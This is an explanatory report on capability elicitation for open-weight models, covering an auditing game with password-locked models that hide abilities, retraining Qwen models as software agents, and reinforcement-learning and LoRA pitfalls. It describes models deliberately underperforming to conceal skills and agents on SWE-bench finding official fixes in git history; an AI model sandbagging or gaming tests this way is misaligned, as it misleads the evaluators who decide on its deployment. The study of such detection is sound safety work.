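The testers first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, and concluded that Cedar, one of the two hiding an ability, was the only model fit to deploy. They then had 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models. For each test, they took one transcript of a stronger Claude model solving a problem and fine-tuned the models on it repeatedly. This fully restored Cedar's hidden ability, and its scores rose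 above those it reached with its password.

They missed Oak because they ran out of time to set up training on tasks with tools. After the game, the researchers ran that training, and a single transcript raised Oak's hacking score by about 36 percentage points. The method worked on an agent, but a skilled team with two working weeks didn't get round to using it on the task that mattered. An evaluation in which people have to choose what to try is less sensitive than its methods are on paper.

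Training on other tasks didn't make up for this. Training Cedar on one science question raised its hacking score by 17 points, but training Oak on reasoning puzzles and on programming didn't improve its hacking. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests also failed on both, although earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, had succeeded this way with training data closer to the test. Anyone checking whether a model can act as an agent should therefore train it on agent tasks rather than rely on a good score on related ones.

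The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so about 23 points of its 36-point gain came from something other than unlocking. The transcript may have taught Oak new habits for using tools. It may also have repaired damage from the locking process, which Taylor and colleagues say in a separate summary tended to harm tool use. The score with the password was therefore only a lower bound on what the weights could do, even though the experiment was designed so that the model's true ability would be known.

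Gains could also overstate a model's ability. After training, most models, locked or not, scored almost perfectly on a tic-tac-toe test, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves in its one example. The simple form of Bayes' theorem leaves out this kind of false success.

Two successes on two locked models give an observed sensitivity of 100%, but a method that worked on only 22% of such models would still succeed on both about 5% of the time. Oak and Cedar also came from the same original model. Taylor and colleagues say that the ten models in their practice and final games are too few to estimate rates.

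### How far this carries over to agents

Fine-tuning is most trustworthy when the evaluator has good examples. A full transcript of an agent at work is a detailed example, much closer to a program than to a multiple-choice letter. Oak's recovery of its hidden ability from a single transcript is consistent with this.

This makes OpenAI's result somewhat more convincing. If earlier training had suppressed professional hacking skill in gpt-oss-120b, learning to imitate successful runs would probably have revealed that skill, so the experiment is good evidence against such a hidden ability.

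But an evaluator of open weights also worries about abilities a model has only partly learned. Greenblatt and colleagues designed their models to represent abilities that some prompt could bring out, and they say the results may not show what further training or better tools could add. The locked model had practised the good answers during locking, and it only had to stop suppressing them. The researchers expect examples to work less efficiently when the good behaviour is less prominent in the model. They also consider their results less informative about ordinary elicitation failures than about deliberate ones.

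Agentic skill may often be half formed in this sense. A model might write any single command and read any error message correctly, yet fail to notice on the fortieth step that its plan stopped making sense on the tenth. No password would fix that, because the model never learned to catch such mistakes. Training would have to build that ability rather than unlock it, which could take far more than one example.

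The tasks are also short. The programming problems need only one reply, and the hacking challenges in the UK exercise are small puzzles. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes finishes a ten-step task 60% of the time, but a hundred-step task less than 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning recovered hidden abilities when the locked model sometimes succeeded by itself, but a model with only partial agent skills may almost never succeed at a long task.

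Some of these tests may be harder than eliciting a half-formed skill from an ordinary model, because a lock trains the model to perform badly and elicitation has to overcome that training. The hardened Qwen model, for example, resisted elicitation far more than an ordinary model would be expected to. This point seems weaker, though, when an evaluator needs long, independent work from a model that has never done any. For such tasks, the near-perfect results with good examples are better read as an upper limit on sensitivity than as an estimate of it.

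Practical difficulties also weaken failed elicitation as evidence. Taylor and colleagues expect that training on the tested task will be hard for many of the tasks where it matters most, and all their tests had clear correct answers, unlike open-ended research. If a model deliberately underperformed during training, a failed attempt would be even less informative.

Evaluators could run a better known-answer test for agents without a password lock. They could take a model that somebody has already trained into a competent agent and give its weights from before that training to a team that doesn't know the outcome. The skill would be as unformed as it is in a real evaluation, and the later success would show that a practical method exists, so a failure by the team would be a true miss. After a dozen such trials, evaluators would have a usable figure for sensitivity.

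## Qwen models retrained as software agents, from 4% to over 40%

Since 2025, several teams have unintentionally run something close to that test by trying to turn the same few Qwen models, open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, into software agents. Each team wanted to build the best agent it could. But because they all started from the same published weights, each later success shows how much an earlier attempt had missed.

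All the teams reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. For each bug, the agent gets the original report and the project's code from before developers fixed the problem. It can read files, edit them and run commands, usually for up to 100 turns. A program then runs tests, and the bug counts as fixed only if all the tests that the official fix repaired now pass and all those that passed before still pass. The score is the share of bugs fixed in a single attempt, so one percentage point is five bugs. A score near 40% has a margin of error of about four points either way, so small gaps between teams mean little.

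### Eight months of work on Qwen3-8B

In May 2025, Cao, Hegde and colleagues published an early attempt, *SkyRL*. They tested the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B in OpenHands, a widely used open scaffold. They switched off the model's "thinking mode", which lets it reason at length before acting. The released model fixed 3.6% of the bugs. Reinforcement learning on about 300 tasks raised the score to 9.4%. The run took 27 hours on eight Nvidia H200 chips, according to NovaSky's documentation for *SkyRL*, so it probably cost a few hundred dollars.

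Someone assessing Qwen3-8B that month could have truthfully reported that a competent team had trained it as an agent and it still failed nine times out of ten. The training set was slightly larger than the 264 hacking challenges that OpenAI used on gpt-oss-120b. Cao and colleagues did not conclude that the model was incapable of acting as an agent, and they called their release "just the beginning".

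In July, the Centre for Software Excellence reached 17.4% in *RepoForge* (2025) by combining supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. In November, Wang, Zhang and colleagues at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, reached 39.4% in *Klear-AgentForge* (2025). Fine-tuning on about 66,000 examples of stronger models fixing bugs brought their model to 38.2%, and reinforcement learning then added about a point.

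*SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B reached 42.2% after supervised fine-tuning alone. It lists the released model at 7.6% in the same scaffold. The 18,000 recordings used for training came from Qwen3-Coder-480B, a much larger open-weight model that Alibaba built for programming.

Wang and colleagues say they started from the "Qwen3-8B base model", but Alibaba published both a base model, from before its training as an assistant, and the finished assistant. If they used the former, the 8.0% that the finished assistant scored in their scaffold isn't strictly a starting score for the same weights. Tao and colleagues also write "base models" but link to the finished assistant, so their rise from 7.6% to 42.2% is the cleanest result in the series. The difference matters little to an attacker, who can download both versions.

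### The same pattern in a larger and an older model

Qwen3-32B started higher, at 23%, and reached 42.2% in *DeepSWE* (2025), a project of the cloud-computing company Together AI and the research group Agentica. The team used only reinforcement learning, with no recordings from a stronger model. They trained on 4,500 real software tasks for six days on 64 H100 chips, which would cost about $18,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

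In *SkyRL-Agent*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) then trained a model on the same tasks with half as much computing. They gave it a better code-search tool during training, because a model that can't find the relevant code rarely fixes anything and so rarely earns a reward. The model scored 39.4% on the test, even without the search tool. The highest score came from Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026), which returned to supervised fine-tuning, using 155,000 recordings.

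| Date | Team | Training of Qwen3-32B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| | As released, in OpenHands | None | 23.2% |
| July 2025 | Together AI, DeepSWE | Reinforcement learning, 4,500 tasks | 42.2% |
| November 2025 | Cao and colleagues, SkyRL-Agent | Reinforcement learning, same tasks | 39.4% |
| November 2025 | Wang and colleagues | Supervised, about 66,000 examples | 55.2% |
| January 2026 | Tao and colleagues | Supervised, 18,000 recordings | 52.6% |
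| February 2026 | Together AI, CoderForge | Supervised, 155,000 recordings | 59.4% |

Later attempts didn't always score higher, and the teams used different scaffolds. But every attempt gained at least 15 points over the released model, and all the supervised attempts gained about 30 or more.

The most extreme case is Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an older model from 2024. As released, it fixed five of the 500 bugs (1.0%). Fine-tuning on 491 usable recordings from SWE-Gym, an early collection of training tasks with working environments, raised its score to 10.6%. A similar project, R2E-Gym, later reached 19.0% with about 3,300 recordings. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reached 52.7% by training in two stages, first on 300,000 recordings and then on another 13,000.

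Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored lower than Qwen3-8B as released but about ten points higher after retraining, although the training recipes differed. The score before training was a poor guide to what training could achieve, which is a reason to be wary of basing an initial belief about a model on such a score.

### What the later attempts did differently

The most obvious change was the number of recordings, which went from hundreds to hundreds of thousands, but most of the benefit seems to come early in that increase. Ludwig and colleagues' 14B model scored 42.1% when trained on recordings from 4,000 tasks and 49.1% with 150,000 tasks. Their 32B model scored 55.7% when trained on only the 13,000 second-stage recordings, and 62.2% when trained on the 300,000 others first. An evaluator doesn't need the largest dataset, but 491 recordings weren't enough.

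The number of recordings can't be the whole explanation, because R2E-Gym's 14B model scored only 26.8% with a few thousand. Its recordings came from about ten software projects, while Ludwig and colleagues drew theirs from more than 3,500. R2E-Gym also used a different teacher model and much shorter recordings, which stopped at 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The median recording in CoderForge is about 38,000 tokens long, so a 20,000-token limit would cut off most of them before the agent had finished and tested its fix. The later teams trained with a context length, the amount of text a model can handle at once, of 128,000 tokens.

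None of the teams varied the training context length alone, so any estimate of its share of the gain is a guess. DeepSWE's team found that raising the context limit beyond 32,000 tokens during testing added at most two points. A longer context probably helps mainly by letting the model see whole recordings during training.

Checking that the recorded fixes worked mattered less than one might expect. Together AI kept only recordings whose fix passed the project's tests, and discarded 103,000 out of 258,000. Wang and colleagues found that the same filter made almost no difference. Tao and colleagues gained 1.2 points by adding 4,000 recordings in which the teacher had found the right files but failed to fix the bug. Ludwig and colleagues had the teacher work without running any code in the first stage, so nobody could check those fixes with tests. The 7B model still scored 46.8% after that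 stage.

The training settings varied widely too. Tao and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 for their 8B model, ten times the rate Together AI used for CoderForge. Most of the teams made three or four passes through the data. Together AI says it did little tuning, but it still got the best score for Qwen3-32B. Supervised fine-tuning on good recordings seems to work without precisely chosen settings, at least within this range.

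Tao and colleagues made two refinements to ordinary training. They stopped the model from learning the steps in which the teacher made an error, such as a malformed command, and they ordered the tasks from easy to hard. Together these refinements added 3.8 points to the 32B model's score, on top of the 25.6 points already gained from ordinary training on their data.

These projects were cheap compared with the seven-figure budget that Wallace and colleagues imagined for an attacker. Together AI spent $130,000 generating its recordings, about 50 cents per attempt. The same teacher model succeeded on about 30% of tasks in a small trial by Tao and colleagues. At that price and success rate, their 14,000 successful recordings would have cost about $24,000. An attacker could now avoid that cost because several of these teams have published their recordings.

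### What stopping early would have concluded

Tao and colleagues also tested their 8B model during its four epochs of training (an epoch is one pass through the data) and sorted the agent's failures into five types. The score rose steadily until the last epoch, but the reasons for failure changed completely.

At first, the agent's most common failure was not reproducing the bug, meaning it never got the program to misbehave as the report described. This accounted for 39% of failures but no longer occurred after one epoch of training. The most common failure was then running out of turns, at 35%. In these cases, the agent had reproduced the bug and found the right lines to change, but reached the 100-turn limit before it finished. Later in training, the main failures were incorrect fixes and looking in the wrong part of the code.

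After the first epoch, the model could find its way around a codebase but was running out of time. Three more passes through the same data made that failure much less important. An evaluator who stopped after the first epoch would naturally have concluded that a model this small can't manage a long task.

Wallace and colleagues also found that gpt-oss-120b wasted time in its failed attempts. That model had much more agent training than Qwen3-8B, so its weaknesses may have been harder to fix. But the Qwen result shows that a record of poor time management isn't enough to establish a limit on what a model can do.

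Together AI noticed that its models often failed to edit files early in training because they kept repeating the text they wanted to replace. A mild penalty on repeated words helped during the first three epochs, so testing those versions without it would have underestimated what they could do. The penalty didn't help the best later versions, which had largely stopped making the mistake.

An attempt can also fail because of the starting model. Wang and colleagues applied the same supervised fine-tuning to a version of Qwen3-8B that had already learned to imitate the long reasoning of a DeepSeek model, and its scores on nearly all their benchmarks fell to almost zero. In the records, the model reasoned for so long before using a tool that it reached its 64,000-token limit without finishing the task. An evaluator who had started from this version would have wrongly concluded that tens of thousands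 of examples couldn't turn an 8B model into an agent.

### Whether scaffolds and thinking modes explain the gains

Published scores for the released Qwen3-8B range from 3.6%, which SkyRL measured with thinking off, to 9.8%. Wang and colleagues measured 8.0% with thinking off and 9.8% with it on, using a simple scaffold to which they had added an editing tool. The released model therefore scored slightly higher in their setup than SkyRL's trained model did in SkyRL's.

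This is a good reason to distrust small gains, including SkyRL's, when the two scores come from different papers. SkyRL's own before-and-after comparison used one setup, so its six-point gain is probably real, but a better scaffold might have given about the same gain without any training.

The later gains are too large for this explanation. Wang and colleagues saw a rise of about 30 points for the 8B model in their own scaffold, and Tao and colleagues saw a rise of 35 points in OpenHands. Thinking mode changed the untrained models' scores by only a few points. For Qwen3-32B, Wang and colleagues report 23.0% with thinking on. With it off, one of their tables gives 18.8% and another gives 23.0%.

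Scaffolds do affect the ranking of the trained models. Cao and colleagues retested DeepSWE in the plain scaffold they used for SkyRL-Agent, which has only a command line and a file editor, and it scored 36.4% instead of 42.2%. Two other models, which had learned to follow a fixed sequence of steps, had so much trouble calling tools that Cao and colleagues left out their scores. Fine-tuning on recordings from one scaffold can make a model perform poorly in others, so an outsider who tests it in a different scaffold may badly underestimate it, as happened with gpt-oss.

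### Whether the models had seen the answers

Until September 2025, the test's packaged copies of the projects could include later changes, among them the official fixes. Agents discovered that they could find these fixes by searching the history in git, a tool programmers use to record changes to their code. Tao and colleagues scored their models with and without access to this history. Without it, the 8B model's score fell from 44.4% to 42.2% and the 32B model's from 57.6% to 52.6%.

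The leak therefore raised scores by two to five points, with the larger gain going to the stronger agent. Many of the other scores may include some of this inflation. When Ludwig and colleagues compared results in 2026, they could mark only their own and SWE-Lego's as free of it. DeepSWE's 42.2% dates from before the repair. Even if five points of it came from the leak, the gain from training would still be about 14 points.

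The models may also have memorised the fixes. The 500 bugs come from public projects, so the official fixes could easily have been in Alibaba's original training data for Qwen. In February 2026, Together AI acknowledged the debate over the benchmark's quality and planned to use other benchmarks as well.

Memorised fixes can't by themselves explain the model's rise from 7.6% to 42.2% after fine-tuning, because they would already have been in the released model's weights and raised its score too. They could explain part of the rise if fine-tuning taught the model to find the right file, where it could then write a fix it remembered. None of these teams ruled this out. A test on bugs reported after the model's release would be the obvious way to check.

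The fine-tuning data could also have contained answers to the test. Wang and colleagues and the DeepSWE team excluded every project that appears in the test. For CoderForge, Together AI removed only tasks that shared a bug report or an exact code version with the test, so other bugs from the same projects could remain. Leftover Django tasks could have raised the score, since 231 of the 500 test bugs come from Django. But CoderForge's 32B model solved 61.9% of the Django bugs and about 57% of the rest, so there is little sign of a special advantage on Django.

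Results in other programming languages also count against leakage as the main explanation. Ludwig and colleagues trained their 32B model only on Python projects, then tested it on 300 tasks in other languages, where it scored 44.1%. Without the first 300,000 recordings, it scored 30.8%. Those recordings came only from Python projects, so they didn't raise the score by showing the model fixes to bugs in other languages.

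### Whether training revealed an ability or taught one

Most of these models learned from a much better agent, which is the most relevant objection to the idea that the released models had hidden capabilities. Qwen3-Coder-480B, the teacher for SWE-Lego, SWE-Hero and CoderForge, scores 69.6% in OpenHands. A small model that learns to imitate it may have gained a skill that the released weights lacked.

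The amount of training needed suggests that it taught the models a new skill rather than uncovering a hidden one. Password-locked models often needed only one good example to recover a hidden programming ability. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B reached only 10.6% after training on 491 recordings, and it needed far more to pass 50%. The new skill was also fairly narrow in the areas tested. SkyRL-Agent's reinforcement learning on software bugs raised Qwen3-32B's score on that kind of task by 15 points, but it added less than three points on tests of command-line work, web research and website use. On the command-line test, the model solved two more tasks out of 80. If training had released a general ability to act as an agent, the other scores should have risen more.

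Other evidence suggests that much of what the agents needed was already in the weights. DeepSWE and SkyRL-Agent gained 19 and 15 points without a teacher to imitate. In both, the model learned only from whether its own fixes passed the tests, so it must have been able to produce some successful attempts from the start. A model that trains on Python recordings but fixes bugs in other languages must have learned those languages before that training.

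Most likely, the released models already knew a great deal about code, and training taught them a way of working: reproduce the bug, find the cause, change as little as possible, and test the result. Training probably also improved their judgement about fixes, but more slowly. It is hard to say how much each part contributed to the final score, and there may be no sharp line between them.

For a decision about publishing weights, it hardly matters whether the training released an old skill or added a new one. An attacker who wants a working agent cares about the cost, and all of this work appears to have been affordable. Either kind of ability therefore counts as a hidden capability.

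Whether training added an ability or released one the model already had matters a lot more for a model that people can use only through the developer's website or programming interface. If nobody outside the developer can fine-tune the model, users can reach an ability that the right prompt could release, but not one that training would have to add. The distinction also matters if the question is whether a model deliberately underperformed in a test, since a model can't conceal a skill it never had.

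The distinction also affects how much harm releasing a model adds. Qwen3-Coder-480B is open-weight and a better agent than any of its students. An attacker with enough hardware could use it directly, so a retrained 8B model mostly adds the ability to run on a cheaper machine. The retrained model would add more harm if its teacher were a closed model that refuses to help criminals.

When an ability is already in the weights, a failure to elicit it mainly reflects the method, but when the ability has to be taught, a failure can go out of date as better teachers appear. OpenAI's estimate could go out of date in the same way. Ludwig and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher partly limits how well their students can perform. Qwen3-Coder-480B didn't exist when Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Coder in 2024, and neither did the large collections of training tasks. An evaluator who reported that year that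 no affordable training would get the 7B model to fix half of these bugs would probably have been right at the time but wrong by 2026.

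## Reinforcement-learning runs that were too short or badly tuned

Most of the best Qwen agents learned from a stronger model's recordings. An evaluator without a suitable teacher has to rely on reinforcement learning. A run can show no improvement for hundreds of training steps and then succeed, and one bad setting can make an otherwise successful run fail.

### Why a run can stay at zero

Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the attempts that succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is

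(1 − p)^n

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 16 attempts at each of 150 tasks, or 2,400 attempts in total. If the model succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that all 2,400 fail is about 9%. If it succeeds once in 10,000, the chance is about 79%, so the evaluator would probably see no successes even though the model can sometimes do the tasks.

While the line is flat, the model usually isn't getting any closer either. Many teams train with GRPO, which compares a group of attempts at the same task. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out what happens when the whole group fails. Each attempt gets an advantage, a number that sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

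advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of 16 attempts earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the success has an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure about −0.26, so training pushes the model strongly towards whatever worked. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the task doesn't change the weights. After 2,400 failures, the model is the same as at the start, and the next 2,400 attempts have the same chance of success.

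Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* by giving failed attempts a reward of −1, so a group of failures still discourages what the model just tried. But this is a weaker signal than a success, because it doesn't show the model what to do instead.

At the start of training, an agent has a very small chance of completing a long task. If every step has to go right, the chance of success is the product of the steps' chances, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains. Five steps at 30% each give a 0.24% chance. On a task of 100 steps, an agent that gets 93.3% of steps right succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, and an agent that gets 91.2% right succeeds about once in 10,000. The two agents would look almost the same in a test of single steps, but in a run of 2,400 attempts the first would probably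 succeed at least once and have something to learn from, while the second probably would not. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so the real difference is smaller.

The same multiplication can make progress look sudden. If training raises the success rate on each of the five steps from 30% to 60%, the chance of finishing the task rises about 30-fold, from 0.24% to 7.8%.

Successful published runs are much longer than 2,400 attempts. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) describes an ordinary mathematics run with about 320,000 attempts, and reports 5.3 million for the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model. At a p of 0.0001, 320,000 attempts would contain about 32 successes even if the model never improved.

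### Partial credit, easier tasks and demonstrations

An evaluator can also raise p, or reward something short of full success. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tried this on puzzles based on Manufactoria, an old browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They turned the game into a small programming language that no model had seen before and wrote new puzzles for it. In one family, the program has to accept tapes that contain a given pattern of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each.

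The model made no progress under ordinary reinforcement learning with an all-or-nothing reward. Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This helped for about 100 steps before progress levelled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. After they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, the model still got fewer than 1% of programs fully right for about 450 steps. Its score then jumped to nearly 100%, a pattern researchers call grokking.

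Each step used 768 attempts, so the second flat stretch alone took about 350,000 attempts. A run of 2,400 attempts would have ended early in the fourth step.

Partial credit didn't always work. On a harder family of puzzles, the share of test cases passed rose a little, then levelled off, and the model never produced a fully correct program.

Training on easier tasks first also gave mixed results. Sun and colleagues trained the model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of about equal difficulty, then on the target family. The model mastered the target almost completely after the intermediate family that involved matching patterns, as the target did. Its score stayed low after the other, which involved reading the colours as binary numbers. An evaluator who had tried only the binary puzzles could easily have concluded that the model could not learn the target task.

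Demonstrations are more direct, because they show the model a success it might never find alone. Cai and colleagues had five models attempt each mathematics problem up to 256 times to find the problems at the edge of each model's ability. They then fine-tuned each model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems before training it with ordinary reinforcement learning. After three such rounds, the models' average pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher than before training. Reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. Cai and colleagues also chose the difficulty of the training problems in each round, so the demonstrations may not account for the whole gain.

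This fits what Greenblatt and colleagues found with password-locked models, which often needed less reinforcement learning after training on 16 middling answers. A better tool can have a similar effect for agents, as Cao and colleagues' code-search tool did for Qwen3-32B.

### The dispute over longer training

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or only makes it more reliable on problems it already solves sometimes. If it only improves reliability, an evaluator could skip the training and sample the released model a few hundred times to see which problems it can solve.

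*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

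Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the untrained model's correct answers to the 25 hardest school-mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They concluded that training had made the models favor solutions they could already produce. A model that had learned by imitating the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its untrained version however many attempts each was given. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change the result.

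*ProRL* (2025), by Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA, reported that long reinforcement-learning training expanded what a model could solve. According to Sun and colleagues, the gains came on tasks where the original model did poorly, specifically puzzles made of letters arranged in two dimensions.

The same team described such training in a separate report, *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in eight consecutive runs totalling about 16,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $32,000 at $2 an hour. When they simply extended the first run, the model's score on programming contests dropped sharply. At other times its scores levelled off.

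Resetting part of the training let the scores rise again. The training method penalises a model for drifting too far from a reference copy, and over time this penalty can outweigh the reward. The reset replaced the reference with a recent version of the model and cleared the training program's running averages. Single-attempt scores ended up 14.7 points higher in mathematics and 54.8 points higher on logic puzzles.

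Some of the puzzle gain came from formatting, because the original model kept putting its answers in the wrong kind of brackets. The scores are also from single attempts, so they don't settle what the untrained model could have done in hundreds of tries. Sun and colleagues' result is better evidence, since their model went from no successes in 128 attempts to solving nearly everything. It shows that reinforcement learning can add an ability, at least for one type of artificial puzzle and with the help of partial credit.

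Chen and colleagues answered Yue and colleagues more directly in 2026. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and tracked the problems that it had failed 256 times in a row before training. After training, the model solved some of these, but it failed on a larger number of problems that it had solved before, so pass@256 fell overall. They attribute this to training mostly on problems the model already solves. A model that solves a problem one time in eight is practically certain to solve it at least once in 256 attempts, so more practice on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it does make the model's answers less varied.

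With about two-thirds of the weight on problems with no success in eight attempts, and most of the rest on problems with one success, pass@256 matched or beat the original model's on all four benchmarks. The improvement was tiny on three of them. On the fourth it was ten points, but that benchmark has only 30 problems, so ten points is three more problems solved.

In Chen and colleagues' standard run, the average single-attempt score on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth pass through the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had suggested that a single process could produce both a decline and a later recovery. Early training strengthens whatever already earns reward, and rare but better choices barely change because the model hardly ever tries them. Once the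 common choices can't get much more likely, the rare ones start to gain. This is plausible, but the argument rests largely on a simplified model of a single choice, and pass@256 in Chen and colleagues' run had not recovered by the twentieth pass.

The number of steps alone therefore doesn't explain the disagreement. The runs that kept improving also had resets, partial credit or a deliberate choice of problems, so an evaluator who only extends an ordinary run shouldn't expect the same improvement.

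Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, short programs and puzzles, where the model gives one reply. Yue and colleagues say the lack of interaction over many turns may be one reason their models found nothing new. Reinforcement learning made Qwen3-32B a better software agent, but that model already fixed nearly a quarter of the bugs before training, so it had plenty of successes to learn from. A model that starts near zero on long agent tasks is closer to Sun and colleagues' case, and each attempt at such a task costs much more than an attempt at a puzzle. Together AI paid 50 cents per attempt to record its much larger teacher model. At that price, 350,000 attempts would cost about $175,000.

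For an evaluator, greater reliability may matter as much as new ability. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 school-mathematics problems that a small model got wrong in its default answer before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 at least once in 64 tries, but only 23.5% on a single try. A person using the model for mathematics can ask again, but an agent that has to get dozens of steps right in a row can't retry each one 64 times unless it can check which try was correct.

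### LoRA and the learning rate

Even with enough attempts, the choice of settings can keep a run from showing what a model could learn. An evaluator on a small budget may use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the model, while LoRA needs only slightly more than running it.

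*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that LoRA learned less from new programming and mathematics data than full fine-tuning did, but preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.545 on a measure of those abilities, and the LoRA version scored 0.617. A reader could reasonably have concluded that a failed LoRA run was weak evidence of inability, because full fine-tuning might still succeed.

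Thinking Machines Lab revised this finding in 2025. Its researchers tried a range of learning rates for each set-up instead of comparing the methods at one setting. They found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Many teams had followed the original LoRA paper and added LoRA's extra trainable values only to the attention layers, which move information between words. The researchers found that adding them to the layers that process each word separately worked much better, even with the same total number of trainable values.

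When both choices were made well, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of examples. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, even the smallest LoRA matched it. The researchers think the smallest size was enough because a pass-or-fail reward carries very little information. A run of 320,000 attempts supplies at most 320,000 bits, while the smallest LoRA for an 8-billion-parameter model has about three million trainable numbers.

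Thinking Machines Lab agrees that LoRA does worse than full fine-tuning when the training data exceeds what the parameters it adds can store, so the largest collections of agent recordings may still need full fine-tuning. The lab tested LoRA on mathematics and general instruction-following, but not on long tasks that use tools.

Still, the mistake it uncovered is easy to make. An evaluator who switches from full fine-tuning to LoRA to save money, and keeps the old learning rate, trains at about a tenth of the best rate for LoRA. The resulting low score would look like a limit of the model or of LoRA. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the result, estimates that LoRA needs about 67% of the computing that full fine-tuning does, which makes it cheaper to try several learning rates.

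Other reinforcement-learning settings can also mislead. *Scaling Up RL* compared two sampling temperatures, which control how varied a model's attempts are. The lower temperature earned more reward at first, but training then became unstable. The higher one started worse but improved steadily and overtook it. A team that chose its temperature from short trials would have picked the wrong one.

### Random seeds and side effects

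Two runs that differ only in their random seeds can also end differently. A random seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the order of the tasks and the words the model tries. At a p of 0.001, about 9% of runs with 2,400 attempts would have no successes and about 10% would have five or more. At a p of 0.0001, five such runs have about a 70% chance of producing at least one success between them, compared with 21% for a single run. One run five times as long has the same chance, and the model can also learn from a success in the remaining attempts.

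Measurements of this variation are scarce for agents, because every repeat takes as much compute as the original run. Niyigaba and colleagues saw a wide spread between repeated attempts to unlock one model, but those were short runs on multiple-choice questions. Researchers often report several seeds, but these may only be repeated tests of the same trained model. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Qwen3-27B for C-to-Rust Code Translation*, averaged their translation results over five seeds, all with the same trained weights, so the average does not show how a second training run would have performed.

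They also found that fine-tuning can improve a model at one task and make it slightly worse at another. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, a newer model that was already a strong software agent, to translate C programs into Rust. Its success rate on that task rose from 72.3% to 87.3%, but its score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 72.4% to 70.6%.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop entirely to the training, which they think caused mild forgetting. That may be right, since they trained the model on a large amount of Rust code and the benchmark's bugs are in Python projects. But the drop is only nine bugs out of 500, and they give no error bars. Chance alone moves a score near 70% by about two points either way. An evaluator who saw only the second benchmark might report that fine-tuning didn't help the model, when it had added a substantial skill that the benchmark doesn't test.

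### What a learning curve can show about stopping

Evaluators usually decide when to stop a training run by looking at the learning curve. A curve that stays flat at zero is informative only if the number of attempts is also known. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, an evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts if each has a 0.001 chance of succeeding, and about 30,000 if the chance is 0.0001. Even then, one or two successes may not be enough to teach the model anything lasting.

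The number of successes is more useful than the average score. Partial credit had levelled off for both of Sun and colleagues' puzzle families, and both full-success rates would have looked like zero on an ordinary chart. But the family that later reached nearly 100% had already produced a few fully correct programs, while the one that stayed at zero had produced none. Sun and colleagues also recommend tracking the hardest tasks separately, because a sudden improvement on a few of them barely changes an average over many tasks.

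A curve can level off above zero for several reasons. One is that many training programs, including Chen and colleagues', lower the learning rate towards zero by a planned end date, which flattens the curve even if the model could still learn. Du and colleagues restarted a run from an apparent plateau and trained for 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate. The model's accuracy, ignoring formatting, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The published scores are all consistent with a test of 120 problems. If the test was that size, the gain was only 13 problems, but it is still a reason not to trust a plateau if nobody has tried training further from it.

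Measuring success on tasks outside the training set helps to identify one kind of plateau. After the fifth pass in Chen and colleagues' run, success on the training problems kept rising, from about 69% to 77%, while the score on other problems stayed at about 72%. More passes through the same problems were unlikely to raise that score, but new training problems might have. OpenAI's early stopping on gpt-oss-120b guards against continuing to train after that point, but the same rule would have ended Sun and colleagues' run during its flat stretch, long before the jump.

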